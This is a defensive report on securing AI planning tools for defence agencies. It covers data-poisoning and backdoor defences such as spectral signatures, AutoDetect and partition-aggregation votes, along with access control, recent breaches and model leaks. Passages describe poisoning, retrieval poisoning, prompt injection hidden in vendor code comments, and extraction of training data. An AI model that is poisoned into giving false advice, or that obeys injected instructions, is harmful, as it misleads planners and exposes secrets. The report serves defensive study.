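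Three of their ten recommendations directly protect the integrity of data: to use reliable sources and record provenance in a signed, append-only database, to verify data in storage and in transit with hashes, and to sign the original data and every revision. Another is to process data on trusted computing infrastructure. Five mainly protect confidentiality: to classify data and control access to it, encrypt it, store it securely, use privacy-preserving techniques, and delete it securely. An agency could follow these five carefully and still train a model on falsified port records. The last recommendation is to keep reassessing the risks.

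The agencies say that if the database fails its certificate check before training, developers should abort the run and audit the whole database. They also recommend content credentials, which attach a signed history to a photograph or video, but warn that this history alone cannot show whether the content is true.

Two other pieces of advice look weaker. The agencies suggest adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples, if there are only a few of them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data. The agencies also suggest that slow changes in a model's performance probably mean drift, while abrupt ones more likely mean an attack. But an attacker can make small changes over many months, and one of the agencies' examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, would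 cause an abrupt change.

The guidance on AI supply chains covers models, software, hardware and outside services as well as data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published it in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The new sections include advice to quarantine outside data and test it before it enters internal systems, and to test whether models perform as expected, according to the summary of changes in the centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026).

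The 2026 guidance also tells organisations to demand an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components. For a model, the list should include its training data sources and known limitations. In the agencies' view, prevention is often more effective than detection for data risks. They warn that a test against reference data is worthless if someone has poisoned the reference data too.

According to one case study in NCSC-NZ's edition, joint reporting on AI data security has "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning training data. That reporting appears to be the May 2025 guidance, which explains how poisoning works and its possible consequences but describes no particular incident. The case study is therefore weak evidence that any state has used data poisoning against a government.

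Both documents are advisory, and neither reports how many agencies follow its advice. The 2026 guidance lets each organisation decide which measures to prioritise. It also recommends writing security requirements into contracts, which would at least bind suppliers.

### Data that arrives unsigned

Much of the data that models learn from has no digital signature. For datasets that are only lists of web addresses, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners report that an attacker could often buy enough lapsed addresses to poison the dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. They recommend that whoever compiles the list add a hash of each item, so that developers can discard anything that has changed. This stops the attack, but it also discards pages that their owners have corrected.

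An attacker could make a false edit to Wikipedia just before one of the twice-monthly snapshots that developers download. The agencies suggest copying pages in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. They concede that reviewers may miss subtle changes.

General web crawls are harder to protect because they have no trusted curator and no original version to hash. The agencies suggest relying on consensus, for example by accepting a picture's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. This makes poisoning more expensive, but it may not stop a state. A program that only counted sites would count the Pravda network's many copies of a claim as independent sources.

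The agencies advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it. Commercial models are usually trained on such data, so the agencies tell buyers to ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. A developer can honestly certify this even if the data contained poison that nobody has found. The agencies call filtering training data "a best-effort endeavor".

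Governments also hold unsigned data, such as old harbour surveys and reports from allies. An agency can hash and sign these records now so that it can detect any later change. But if someone falsified a survey five years ago, the false version will pass the check.

### Screening for records that look wrong

An agency can also look for suspicious content. The simplest outlier test flags any value more than, say, three standard deviations from the average. In the battle example, this test would catch the false records of 0.030 but miss nearly all of the 100 records raised by 20%, because those are only about 1.5 standard deviations from the average.

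A picture has no single number to test, so analysts can use the model's own internal description of it. In 2018 Tran, Li and Madry proposed a method called spectral signatures. Analysts first train a model on the suspect data and record the vector **r**ᵢ that the model produces internally for each example. For all the examples with one label, they calculate the average vector **r̄** and find the direction **v** in which the vectors vary most. Each example then gets the score

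(**v** · (**r**ᵢ − **r̄**))².

Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures labelled "truck" contain a backdoor trigger. The genuine trucks differ in many small ways, but the trigger moves all 50 poisoned pictures in the same direction, so these pictures tend to get high scores. The analysts remove the highest-scoring pictures and train again. As with TRIM, they have to guess how many to remove. A handful of poisoned pictures may also be too few to affect **v**.

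All such filters rely on a difference between poisoned and genuine data. An attacker who knows the filter can make that difference smaller by running the same test beforehand and keeping only the false records that pass. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which rule-of-thumb defences, including the filtering of training data, failed against attackers who adapted to them.

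### AutoDetect and the military vehicles

One of the few screening studies with military data comes from the Dutch research organisation TNO. For *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They poisoned part of it by adding a small patterned square to some images and labelling the vehicles in them as military trucks. A model that learned this connection would classify any vehicle near such a square as a military truck.

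The attack worked poorly. It never succeeded more than 10% of the time when 20% of the training images were poisoned. At 40%, its success rate reached 52%, but the model's overall score on clean images fell from 94 to about 72 out of 100, which testers would surely notice. The model also misclassified many images without a square, often at a similar rate, so the wrong labels may have caused more of the errors than the square.

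AutoDetect looks for the squares with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The team trained it on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange patterns badly. The software measures the rebuilding error in every area of 25 by 25 pixels and flags the image if the largest error would be unusual in clean images.

The team scored the method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military images. PAD, a tool designed to find and remove such squares, scored 0.902, and PaDiM, a method from factory inspection, scored 0.538.

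These results apply to squares of 25 by 25 pixels in images of 320 by 320. On a large collection of everyday photographs, AutoDetect's score fell from 0.965 to 0.527 for squares 15 pixels wide and to 0.503 for 10 pixels, which is no better than chance. The results from Liezenga and colleagues give reason to worry about such small squares, although the team doubts that they can poison a model well enough to matter. When the team poisoned 30% of the images, the newer of the two models it attacked was most vulnerable to the smallest square, which succeeded 39% of the time.

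A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms, because poison is rare in real data, whereas half of the team's test images were poisoned. Suppose an agency has 100,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, and a detector that catches 95% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It would flag 95 poisoned images and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than one flagged image in 50 would be poisoned. That would still save work, since staff would inspect about 5,000 images instead of 100,000.

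AutoDetect needs some clean images for comparison, but the team used only 99, few enough for a person to check by hand. They added all the squares digitally and did not test real ones painted on vehicles. They also did not test whether removing the flagged images would repair the poisoned model.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Another approach limits the harm done by the poisoned data that will inevitably get through. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate shares, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A hash of each record determines its share, so adding one record never moves another.

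Suppose the headquarters trains 51 models to judge whether the first port will stay open all winter, and they vote 33 to 18 for yes. Adding or removing a record affects one share, so it can change at most one vote. If seven models switch sides, the vote becomes 26 to 25 and the answer is still yes. If eight switch, it becomes 25 to 26. An attacker therefore can't reverse this answer by adding or removing seven records, but might do it with eight if each one falls in a different share and changes that model's vote. In general, the answer is safe against

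⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2⌋

added or removed records, where *n*₁ is the number of votes for the winner, *n*₂ is the number for the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the gap counts as one smaller.

Altering a record can change two votes instead of one, because its new content gives it a new hash, which may move it from one model's share of the data to another's. The 33–18 result is therefore guaranteed against only three altered records, since four could change eight votes. It is guaranteed against seven if altered records stay in their shares, as they do in a version of the method that Levine and Feizi designed for attackers who change only labels.

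The headquarters can use this guarantee even if its data already contains false records. If someone has added up to seven, removing them would not change the answer. But the guarantee applies to one answer at a time. On the next question, the same 51 models might split 27 to 24, and the guarantee would then cover only one record. It also assumes that the models share nothing an attacker has tampered with. If the headquarters makes all 51 by fine-tuning the same downloaded model, a backdoor in that model could change every vote.

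### How much poison the vote can withstand

Levine and Feizi measured how many added or removed records the vote was certain to withstand for at least half of their test images.

| Training data | Models | Records withstood | Share of the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 0.75% | 95.9% |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 0.85% | 93.4% |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 9 | 0.018% | 70.2% |
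| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 5 | 0.010% | 55.7% |
| 39,209 road signs | 50 | 20 | 0.051% | 89.2% |
| 39,209 road signs | 100 | 4 | 0.010% | 55.9% |

Adding more models doesn't always strengthen the guarantee, because each one then learns from less data. Models trained on too little data make more mistakes and their votes scatter, which narrows the lead of the winning answer.

These guarantees are small compared with published attacks, except for the digits, which are an easy task. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) cites an attack that planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.01% of the data, about what the weaker guarantees in the table cover. Müller and colleagues' attacker controlled 2% of the warfarin records, more than any of the guarantees covers. A developer would need about 500 separate models, even if they all agreed,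 to guarantee an answer against 250 planted documents, the number used in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

A vote among models often withstands more poisoned data than its guarantee covers, because one false record is rarely enough to change a model's answer. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested this on 1.28 million images. With 16 models, the guarantee can never cover more than eight poisoned images. A backdoor planted with 32 images succeeded 70% of the time against a single model but only 23% against the vote of 16. With 384 images, the vote gave almost no protection, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 98% against one model. A much subtler backdoor, triggered by a single pixel and planted with 1,281 images, succeeded 67% of the time against one model but only 0.4% against the vote.

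Wang and Feizi attribute the effect to splitting the data, which means each model is trained on fewer poisoned examples. A model often learns a backdoor only after training on a certain number of them.

### The cost in accuracy and computing

In the same experiment, a single model identified 52.5% of clean images correctly. Three models voting together identified 35.9%, and 16 identified 18.3%. The task was unusually hard, since each image belonged to one of 1,000 categories. On an easier version, in which the correct category only had to be among 100 guesses, the score fell from 97.0% with one model to 83.2% with 16.

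Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of models by dividing the number of available records by the number that one model needs to do the task well. If one model needs 10,000 records and an agency has 500,000, the agency can train about 50 models. Military planners will often have far too few records for this. In the battle example, splitting the 400 records of past engagements among 51 models would give each model about eight.

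Using many models requires less extra computing than one might expect. Training 16 small models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large one, because each model has less to learn and can be smaller. But the time to process 50,000 images rose from 15 seconds to as much as 119, because every model has to process every image.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues found a way to get a stronger guarantee from fewer models when the attacker can change only labels. They calculate how many changed labels each model can tolerate, whereas Levine and Feizi assume that one changed record is always enough to change a model's vote. If each of the headquarters' models needed at least three changed labels before it switched, reversing the 33–18 vote would take at least 24 changes instead of eight. On one set of photographs, the guarantee for 10 models covered up to 26.5% more label changes than the guarantee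 for 1,000 models under the earlier method. However, the exact calculation applies to idealised neural networks of infinite width, and it does not cover false records that an attacker adds.

### Votes on written advice

Voting is harder to apply to a language model because it can word the same answer in many ways, and each word affects the next. Ghitu and Wicker have the models vote on each token in turn. They distinguish a guarantee that no word will change from a guarantee that a particular harmful answer will not appear. Planners would usually care more about the second, because they don't mind whether a report begins "The first port" or "Port one" as long as it doesn't recommend the wrong port.

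Their method could guarantee that an agent would not make certain harmful requests to other software even if an attacker changed up to 0.5% of the training data. In tests of actual backdoor attacks, splitting the data cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. The method makes answering much slower, a problem they describe as unsolved. Training only part of each model speeds up the method but weakens the guarantee.

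Ghitu and Wicker also describe Xiang and colleagues' (2024) defence against retrieval poisoning. The model answers the question once for each retrieved document, without seeing the others, and the software combines the answers. A single planted memo therefore influences only one answer. The defence would have helped little in Zou and colleagues' main experiment, where nearly all the retrieved passages were false.

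### Shares that follow the suppliers

The agencies behind both sets of guidance recommend ensembles, which combine several models, although NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that the cost may not be justified in lower-risk situations. An agency could make an ensemble more useful by training a separate model on each supplier's data instead of dividing records by hash. Signatures would then stop one supplier from adding records to another's share. The same arithmetic would apply to suppliers instead of records, so if 51 suppliers' data trained 51 models and the models voted 33 to 18, seven suppliers could not reverse the answer, however many records they falsified.

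This arrangement would suit data that many contributors supply, such as the warfarin records. It would work less well where suppliers cover different regions, because a model trained only on Baltic ports may perform poorly on Pacific ones. It would also fail if several suppliers bought their figures from the same source, so the agency would have to know each supplier's sources before it counted the votes as independent.

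## How do intruders get in, and what does access control stop?

Hashes and signatures can show that a file has changed, but they can't stop someone from reading it or changing it through a genuine account. Access control has to do that. An intruder can get past it by exploiting a flaw in the software that enforces the rules or by taking over the account of someone with the right permissions. An employee or supplier may already have those permissions.

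### Why a planning tool is a rich target

A spy trying to learn which of the three ports a headquarters favours might once have had to break into separate systems for harbour surveys, ship charters, fuel and unit readiness. A planning tool works better if it can draw on all of them at once. In 2025 Lieutenant General Jeth Rey complained that the Army's data was "siloed in all these different places", according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. NGC2's shared data layer is meant to end this. The silos slowed planners down, but they also limited what a break-in exposed to the data in one system.

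The facts also reveal more when combined. An order for fuel, a charter for shallow-draught ships and a request to inspect some cranes may all be unclassified, but anyone who sees all three can work out which port the headquarters has chosen and roughly when it will move. American classification rules allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts for this reason. But a planning tool produces new compilations all day, and there may be nobody to decide whether any of them should be classified.

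### The memo on the NGC2 prototype

Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer in the Army's information office, wrote in the NGC2 memo he signed on 5 September 2025 that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, which carries a Reuters report, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, and the system did not log what they did. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua identifies the missing safeguard as role-based access control, which ties permissions to a person's job.

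The platform also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. He judged that an adversary was likely to gain lasting, undetected access. There is no public report that an intruder used the weaknesses described in the memo.

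Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir and Chiulli could both be right, because he was describing the whole system, including other companies' applications. Chiulli's supervisor, the Army's chief information officer Leonel Garciga, told Reuters (2025) that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

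By August 2026 NGC2 had more than 40 applications. Army officials told reporters that each one goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters service, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army Cyber Command had also tested the platform's defences over the previous year. In one recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

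These accounts mainly address Chiulli's complaint about unchecked software. The quarantine shows that the Army can watch what an application does, which is different from recording what each soldier reads. The public evidence on who can see what is much more limited, consisting of the 2025 statements and a general's description of security controls that run in the background after a soldier logs in. After an exercise in early 2026, the Army's own testers still listed a review of the system's vulnerabilities among the subjects for later tests, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. The platform is probably much safer than it was in September 2025, but most of the evidence comes from the people responsible for the platform.

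### What analysts' searches reveal

On 24 November 2026 the New York Times reported a breach of a system that American spy agencies use for open-source intelligence, the analysis of public and commercially available material. The breach affected the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), which reprints the article. Anonymous sources in the article said that the intruders had exposed some unclassified information but no classified material, and one said that the agencies had resolved the problem. ODNI said publicly that the breach had not disrupted critical capabilities.

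The Associated Press described a breached CIA system that may or may not be the same network, and neither news organisation established whether the intruders viewed, copied or removed anything, as IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach* points out.

Analysts' searches of news articles could be valuable to a spy, even though the stolen articles themselves would be of little use. Ben Bernstein, an adviser at the security company Huntress, said that the searches could reveal American intelligence priorities and blind spots, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*. If analysts looked up the depth of a minor harbour forty times in a week, an adversary would learn that the harbour mattered to somebody and that the Americans did not already know its depth. Nobody has confirmed that these intruders saw any searches.

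Bernstein added that such systems are hard to secure because they need a connection to the public internet. One way to protect the searches is to copy public material in bulk onto a closed network and search it there. Outsiders can then see only that the agency copied a large collection. But the copies take up a lot of storage and soon go out of date, so this method suits harbour surveys better than news.

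Some of the New York Times' sources believe that the intruders used ARTEX, a program in which AI agents do much of the work of a break-in. A developer using the name "Autumn-27" published it in July 2026 for organisations to test their own defences. The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals and others had used it since at least August against targets in many sectors, including government and defence. Some of those attacks went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The FBI did not name any government department that attackers had breached with ARTEX in its warning, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*.

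Investigators suspect China, partly because of ARTEX, a tool that a Chinese engineer wrote. The tool is weak evidence, since anyone could download it until its author withdrew it in October, and copies still circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

The three-hour figure matters for the choice of defences because staff who read the security alerts each morning may find that the intruder has already left. Limiting an account's permissions protects the data outside them at any hour, however fast the attacker works.

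### Cloud One and the layer above the applications

Three days later, Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud computing platform. Cloud One runs scores of applications, including one that combines air defence radar feeds from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. One source said that the intruders had reached the control plane, according to the Reuters report, which Global News carried as *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*.

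The control plane is the layer through which administrators start and stop applications, connect them to data and grant permissions. Someone who controls it may be able to read the munitions tracker's records without a password, by giving themselves access or copying the disk that stores them. The source said that intruders could in theory check the status of aircraft or the movement of spare parts, but did not know whether these intruders had done so.

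The Associated Press gave a milder account the next day. Its single anonymous source called the breach a minor nuisance that had not affected any classified or mission-critical system, and said the military had dealt with the threat, according to ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). The Air Force would not comment on the details to either agency.

| | Reuters, 27 November | Associated Press, 28 November |
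|---|---|---|
| Sources | Five people, all anonymous | One person, anonymous |
| Timing | Discovered in the past month or so | Hackers got in during early 2026 |
| What they reached | The control plane, according to one source | No classified or mission-critical system |
| Theft | Unknown | Not mentioned |
| Effects | Updates blocked, transfers of applications paused, some administrators' rights revoked | A minor nuisance |

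The two accounts are compatible on most points. A spy could read a list of munitions without disrupting anything, and so without having an "impact" as an operations officer would use the word. If both dates are right, the breach went undetected for months. But the incident seems more than a minor nuisance, because it stopped the Air Force from updating its applications and, according to the AP's own source, two White House councils are investigating it. The control plane claim and the assurance about critical systems each depend on one person, so neither is firm. By 28 November nobody had publicly identified the intruders.

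### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, each account has only the permissions that its owner's job requires, for only as long as the job requires them. Suppose 500 people use a planning tool, and an adversary has a 1% chance of taking over any one account in a year. If everyone can read the war plan, the chance that the adversary gets it is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

If only ten people can read it, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, so it doesn't cover a software flaw that opens every account at once.

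Least privilege would have removed the NGC2 prototype's worst defect, which was that a supply clerk's stolen account could have exposed everything. With least privilege, that account would have exposed only supply records. In the open-source intelligence system, least privilege could have limited a thief with one analyst's account to that analyst's searches. It would have protected less if the intruders took over the search software itself, because that software has to handle everyone's queries.

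The principle applies to administrators too. One person who can create accounts, read stored data and delete logs on Cloud One is a single point of failure. The Air Force could divide those powers among several people. Revoking some administrators' rights after the breach may have been a step towards this or a temporary precaution. The FBI's advice on ARTEX also includes allowing cloud administration only from trusted networks, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*. That could have kept an outsider away from a control plane, unless they had already got into a trusted network.

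### Rules that look at more than the job title

Role-based control gives every logistics planner the same permissions. That is too broad if only six of them are working on a particular operation. Attribute-based access control can be more precise, because it compares facts about the person, the document, the action and the circumstances each time. A rule for the port comparison might be:

allow if (clearance ≥ marking) and (operation ∈ assignments) and (device is approved) and (action ∈ permitted actions).

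A planner with a secret clearance who is assigned to the operation can open the comparison on an approved laptop. If she transfers to another operation, an administrator changes one entry in her record and she loses access to all the documents from the first. If each document had its own list of permitted readers, someone would have to find and edit every list that included her.

Such a rule would have checked both clearance and need in the NGC2 prototype, where Chiulli found that the system checked neither. Among the spy agencies, it could have stopped one agency's account from seeing another's searches. It might have done little to protect Cloud One, since an intruder in the control plane may be able to edit the rule.

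Attribute-based control also depends on correct attributes. If someone marks a secret document as unclassified, the software will show it to people who should not see it. An attacker with edit access to the personnel records can add an assignment to an accomplice's file, and every later check will approve the accomplice. The agency must therefore protect these records at least as carefully as the plans.

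### The right to read and the right to alter

Many accounts that need to read a number have no reason to change it. In the port example, a headquarters could set permissions like these:

| Account | Port records | Draft plans |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour analyst | Read and alter | No access |
| Planner | Read | Read and alter |
| Planning tool | Read, if the person asking may read | Read on the same condition, and add new drafts |
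| Vendor's engineer | No access (works on invented data) | No access |

A spy with the planner's account could steal the plan but could not change the first port's capacity from 600 tonnes a day to 480. The harbour analyst's account would let the spy falsify that figure but not see which port the planners chose. The headquarters could also require a second analyst to approve any change to the figure, so that one stolen account would not be enough to falsify it.

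If the planning tool's own account can read every document and the tool will answer anyone, a junior user can get a secret by asking for it, even if the rules for human accounts are strict. The tool should therefore search only the documents that the user may open. A model trained on secret documents may still repeat them in its answers, whatever the file permissions are.

The Bell–LaPadula rules protect only confidentiality. In the 1970s Kenneth Biba proposed reversing them to protect integrity, so that information flows only from more trustworthy sources to less trustworthy ones. Without such a rule, a planning tool could copy a planted claim into a secret assessment, but a tool that followed it strictly could not read a news website. A workable compromise is to have a person review outside material before it enters the trusted store.

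The public accounts of all three cases focus on who could read data. No one has reported that the intruders altered anything, but this is weak reassurance for Cloud One, where control of the administrative layer can allow someone to both read and change data. Tampering with the open-source system would also matter, because spy agencies use its contents to inform their judgments. An intruder who could edit it might plant a false harbour report without having to manipulate a search engine.

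### Zero trust

Older networks often checked users only when they entered, so an intruder who got in could try to reach every system inside. Zero trust checks the user, the device and the permission again for each request, even if it comes from inside the network. Gary Buchanan, NGA's security chief, described it as a return to need-to-know with an "assumed breach mentality", according to MeriTalk's *Military Cyber Leaders Accelerate Zero Trust, Modernization Efforts*. The Pentagon has worked on zero trust since 2022 and wants to complete it across the department in fiscal 2027.

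The NGC2 prototype was nearly the opposite of zero trust, because anyone who logged in could reach everything. Zero trust would have limited an intruder there, even one with stolen credentials. In the intelligence case, it might have stopped the intruders from moving on to other systems. A source told CyberScoop that no other systems were at risk, which is consistent with good internal checks, but the intruders may not have tried to reach any.

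Buchanan said in February 2026 that NGA was in the second year of its programme and on schedule. Nine months later, the breach affected NGA and other agencies. Nobody has said publicly which agency ran the breached system or what controls it had, so the breach does not show that NGA's programme failed.

The software that makes zero trust's checks also has administrators, and an intruder who gains their level of access can change what it approves. Zero trust could have made it harder to reach Cloud One's control plane, but it would have done much less to protect the applications below once an intruder was there. Three months before the breach became public, the Army had moved the organisation that manages its own cloud services under Army Cyber Command, according to Federal News Network's *Army moves cloud management under its Cyber Command* (2026). This puts the people who run the Army's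 control plane and the people who defend it under one commander, but it doesn't reduce the control that an intruder there would have over the applications.

### Separate networks for separate secrets

Governments also keep classified information on networks with no ordinary connection to the internet or to less secret systems. Files enter or leave these networks only at a few controlled points. This separation does not depend on thousands of permissions being correct, so it can still protect the information when someone sets one wrongly.

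Separation is probably why officials could say so quickly that the intelligence breach had not touched classified material. The AP's source gave the same assurance about Cloud One. If these statements are accurate, separation limited the damage in both cases. The NGC2 prototype, by contrast, let users open material regardless of clearance, so any information above a user's level lost this protection once it entered the platform.

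Planning tools make it harder to keep classification levels separate because planners want one answer that draws on every level. Thunderforge, for instance, is designed for several levels. The safest arrangement is to run a separate copy of the tool on each network and let information move only from lower to higher classification levels. The copy on the lower network then gives poorer advice because it lacks the more highly classified data, and staff have to know which copy to use for which answers.

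### What a log would have shown

An activity log records which account opened or changed which item, and when. It lets investigators work out what a thief took, though it doesn't stop the theft. Without a log, a headquarters that discovered an intruder in the NGC2 prototype would have had to assume the intruder had read everything. It might then have had to replace every plan on the system, including those nobody had opened.

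Neither the spy agencies nor the Air Force has said what its intruders read. They may know and prefer not to tell the adversary, or their logs may be incomplete. To show what the intruders read on Cloud One, the logs would have to go back to early 2026, if the AP's source is right about the date, and be stored where the control plane's administrators cannot delete them. Logs of an intelligence system contain the analysts' searches, so an agency should restrict them as tightly as the plans.

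### Outsiders, insiders and vendors

Software that checks only passwords can't distinguish an employee from an outsider with a stolen password. A device check can catch the outsider, who is usually on an unfamiliar computer. It would not catch a disloyal planner, who uses her own laptop and has a genuine reason to read the plan. Restricting her to the plans she needs for her job (least privilege) limits how many she can take, and a log makes it more likely that someone will catch her, but neither can stop her from memorising details of a plan she is allowed to read.

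Vendors are harder to classify, because their software runs inside the system every day even though their employees may never log in. In 2024 hackers got into the U.S. Treasury's network through a technical support tool, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. In a newer case from the FBI's warning, attackers compromised a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers. That figure counts attempts, not confirmed breaches, according to IBTimes UK, although Infosecurity Magazine describes it as access to those customers. The FBI also found that ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems such as supplier portals, and an army with 60 vendors has many of these to protect.

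Least privilege helps here if an agency applies it to programs as well as people. An application that draws maps needs to read terrain and unit positions, but it doesn't need to see ammunition stocks or change any of this data. If the 25 serious flaws in one NGC2 application had let an attacker take it over, such limits would have confined the attacker to that application's data, but in the prototype the attacker might have got much further.

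*Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Army also plans to vet vendors' software before it reaches the network. The project, announced in October 2026, will use AI to do this in an isolated environment, mainly to get the software onto the network faster. Isolation is sensible because it limits the harm malicious code can do during vetting. But the AI could be vulnerable to prompt injection, since a vendor can hide an instruction in a code comment. The Army would also have to vet every update, because a vendor can deliver clean code first and change it later.

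### Planning depends on sharing

Restricting access can damage a plan in the same way as poisoned data. Suppose army engineers report that the first port's cranes are broken, but the planner comparing the ports has no permission to read engineering reports. The tool will use the old capacity of 600 tonnes a day and recommend the wrong port, even though nobody has tampered with the data and every access rule has worked as intended.

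Strict controls also slow users down. An early version of NGC2's tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors redesign it so that soldiers log in once. In Federal News Network's *Ensuring seamless access in contested environments with zero trust* (2026), Matt McDougall, a technical adviser at one of the Army's commands, says one of the largest hurdles is applying controls "without hindering operational tactical organizations". The Army's leaders have signalled that they favour speed. A July 2026 memo on buying software told staff that cybersecurity processes "will enable, not impede, rapid delivery", and that Army organisations should accept one another's security approvals. This avoids repeated reviews, but it also means that a flawed application can spread across the Army if one organisation carelessly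 approves it.

Poor security also discourages people from sharing information. After suspected foreign hackers breached the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses the cost of proposed laws, some congressional offices cut back their emails to it, according to Newser's *Suspected Foreign Hackers Breach CBO Systems* (2025). The breach may have exposed messages between those offices and the budget office's researchers. Analysts who hear less from the people drafting a law may estimate its cost less accurately, even if the hackers never change any figures. On Cloud One, the response to the breach stopped staff from installing security fixes just as the technology industry was disclosing a batch of serious flaws.

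Emergency access, which hospitals use in some form for patient records, can reduce the conflict between secrecy and speed. After a cyclone, a relief planner could open a restricted engineering report immediately by giving a reason. The system would alert the report's owner and end the permission after a day, and a reviewer would check each use. This works for reading records, because a delay can lead to deaths and most requests will be honest. Changing records is riskier because planners may act on a false capacity figure before the reviewer sees it, so an agency might still require a second person to approve changes during an emergency.

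## How can the model itself give secrets away?

A planning tool can give away secrets even when its network is secure and only authorised people use its accounts. The model generates answers from its training text and the documents that the software gives it, so someone who can question the model, or plant a document among those it uses, may recover some of that material. The vectors the tool stores for retrieval and the pattern of its encrypted traffic can also reveal information.

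Researchers have demonstrated some of these leaks on products that companies sell, and others only on models they trained themselves.

| Leak | What the attacker needs | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of documents that the asker should not see | An ordinary user's account | Deployed products |
| Prompt injection that sends data out | A way to get an email or document to the tool | Deployed products |
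| Recovery of memorised training text | Permission to question the model | Deployed models, with published books |
| Membership inference (testing whether a record was in the training data) | The record itself, and the probabilities the model gives to its words | Laboratory models |
| Reconstruction of text from vectors | Stolen vectors and, usually, access to the encoder | Commercial encoders, with the researchers' own texts |
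| Inference of a conversation's topic | A view of the encrypted traffic | Deployed services, with the researchers' own traffic |
| Discovery of how a tool ranks options | Repeated questions | A worked example only |

### Checking permissions before the search

The simplest leak happens when the retrieval software has wider permissions than the person asking. Permission-aware retrieval prevents this by checking the asker's right to each document, but the timing of the check matters. Suppose a supply clerk asks about the next operation, and four of the five best-matching passages are secret. If the software fetches all five and then discards four, a fault in the discarding step can put secret text into the answer. Even when that step works, the answer uses only one passage. If the database excludes secret documents before it searches, the clerk gets the five best passages he may read, and no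 later program handles the secret ones.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones. It cites a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which checks inside the database cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That difference of about two queries could be luck, so the design is a better argument for early checks than the measurement is.

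Early checks work only if the permissions are correct. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails and files, shows users only what they already have permission to see. But John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that employees can often see far more than anyone intended, because folders are shared with the whole company and nobody has reviewed group permissions for years. The effort of searching used to protect such files. An officer with access to 40,000 documents might never come across the one that names the port, but a retrieval tool can find it in seconds. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells controls for AI agents, told John he had seen many cases of agents revealing material to employees who should not have had access. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Microsoft also calls oversharing one of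 the most common risks of introducing Copilot.

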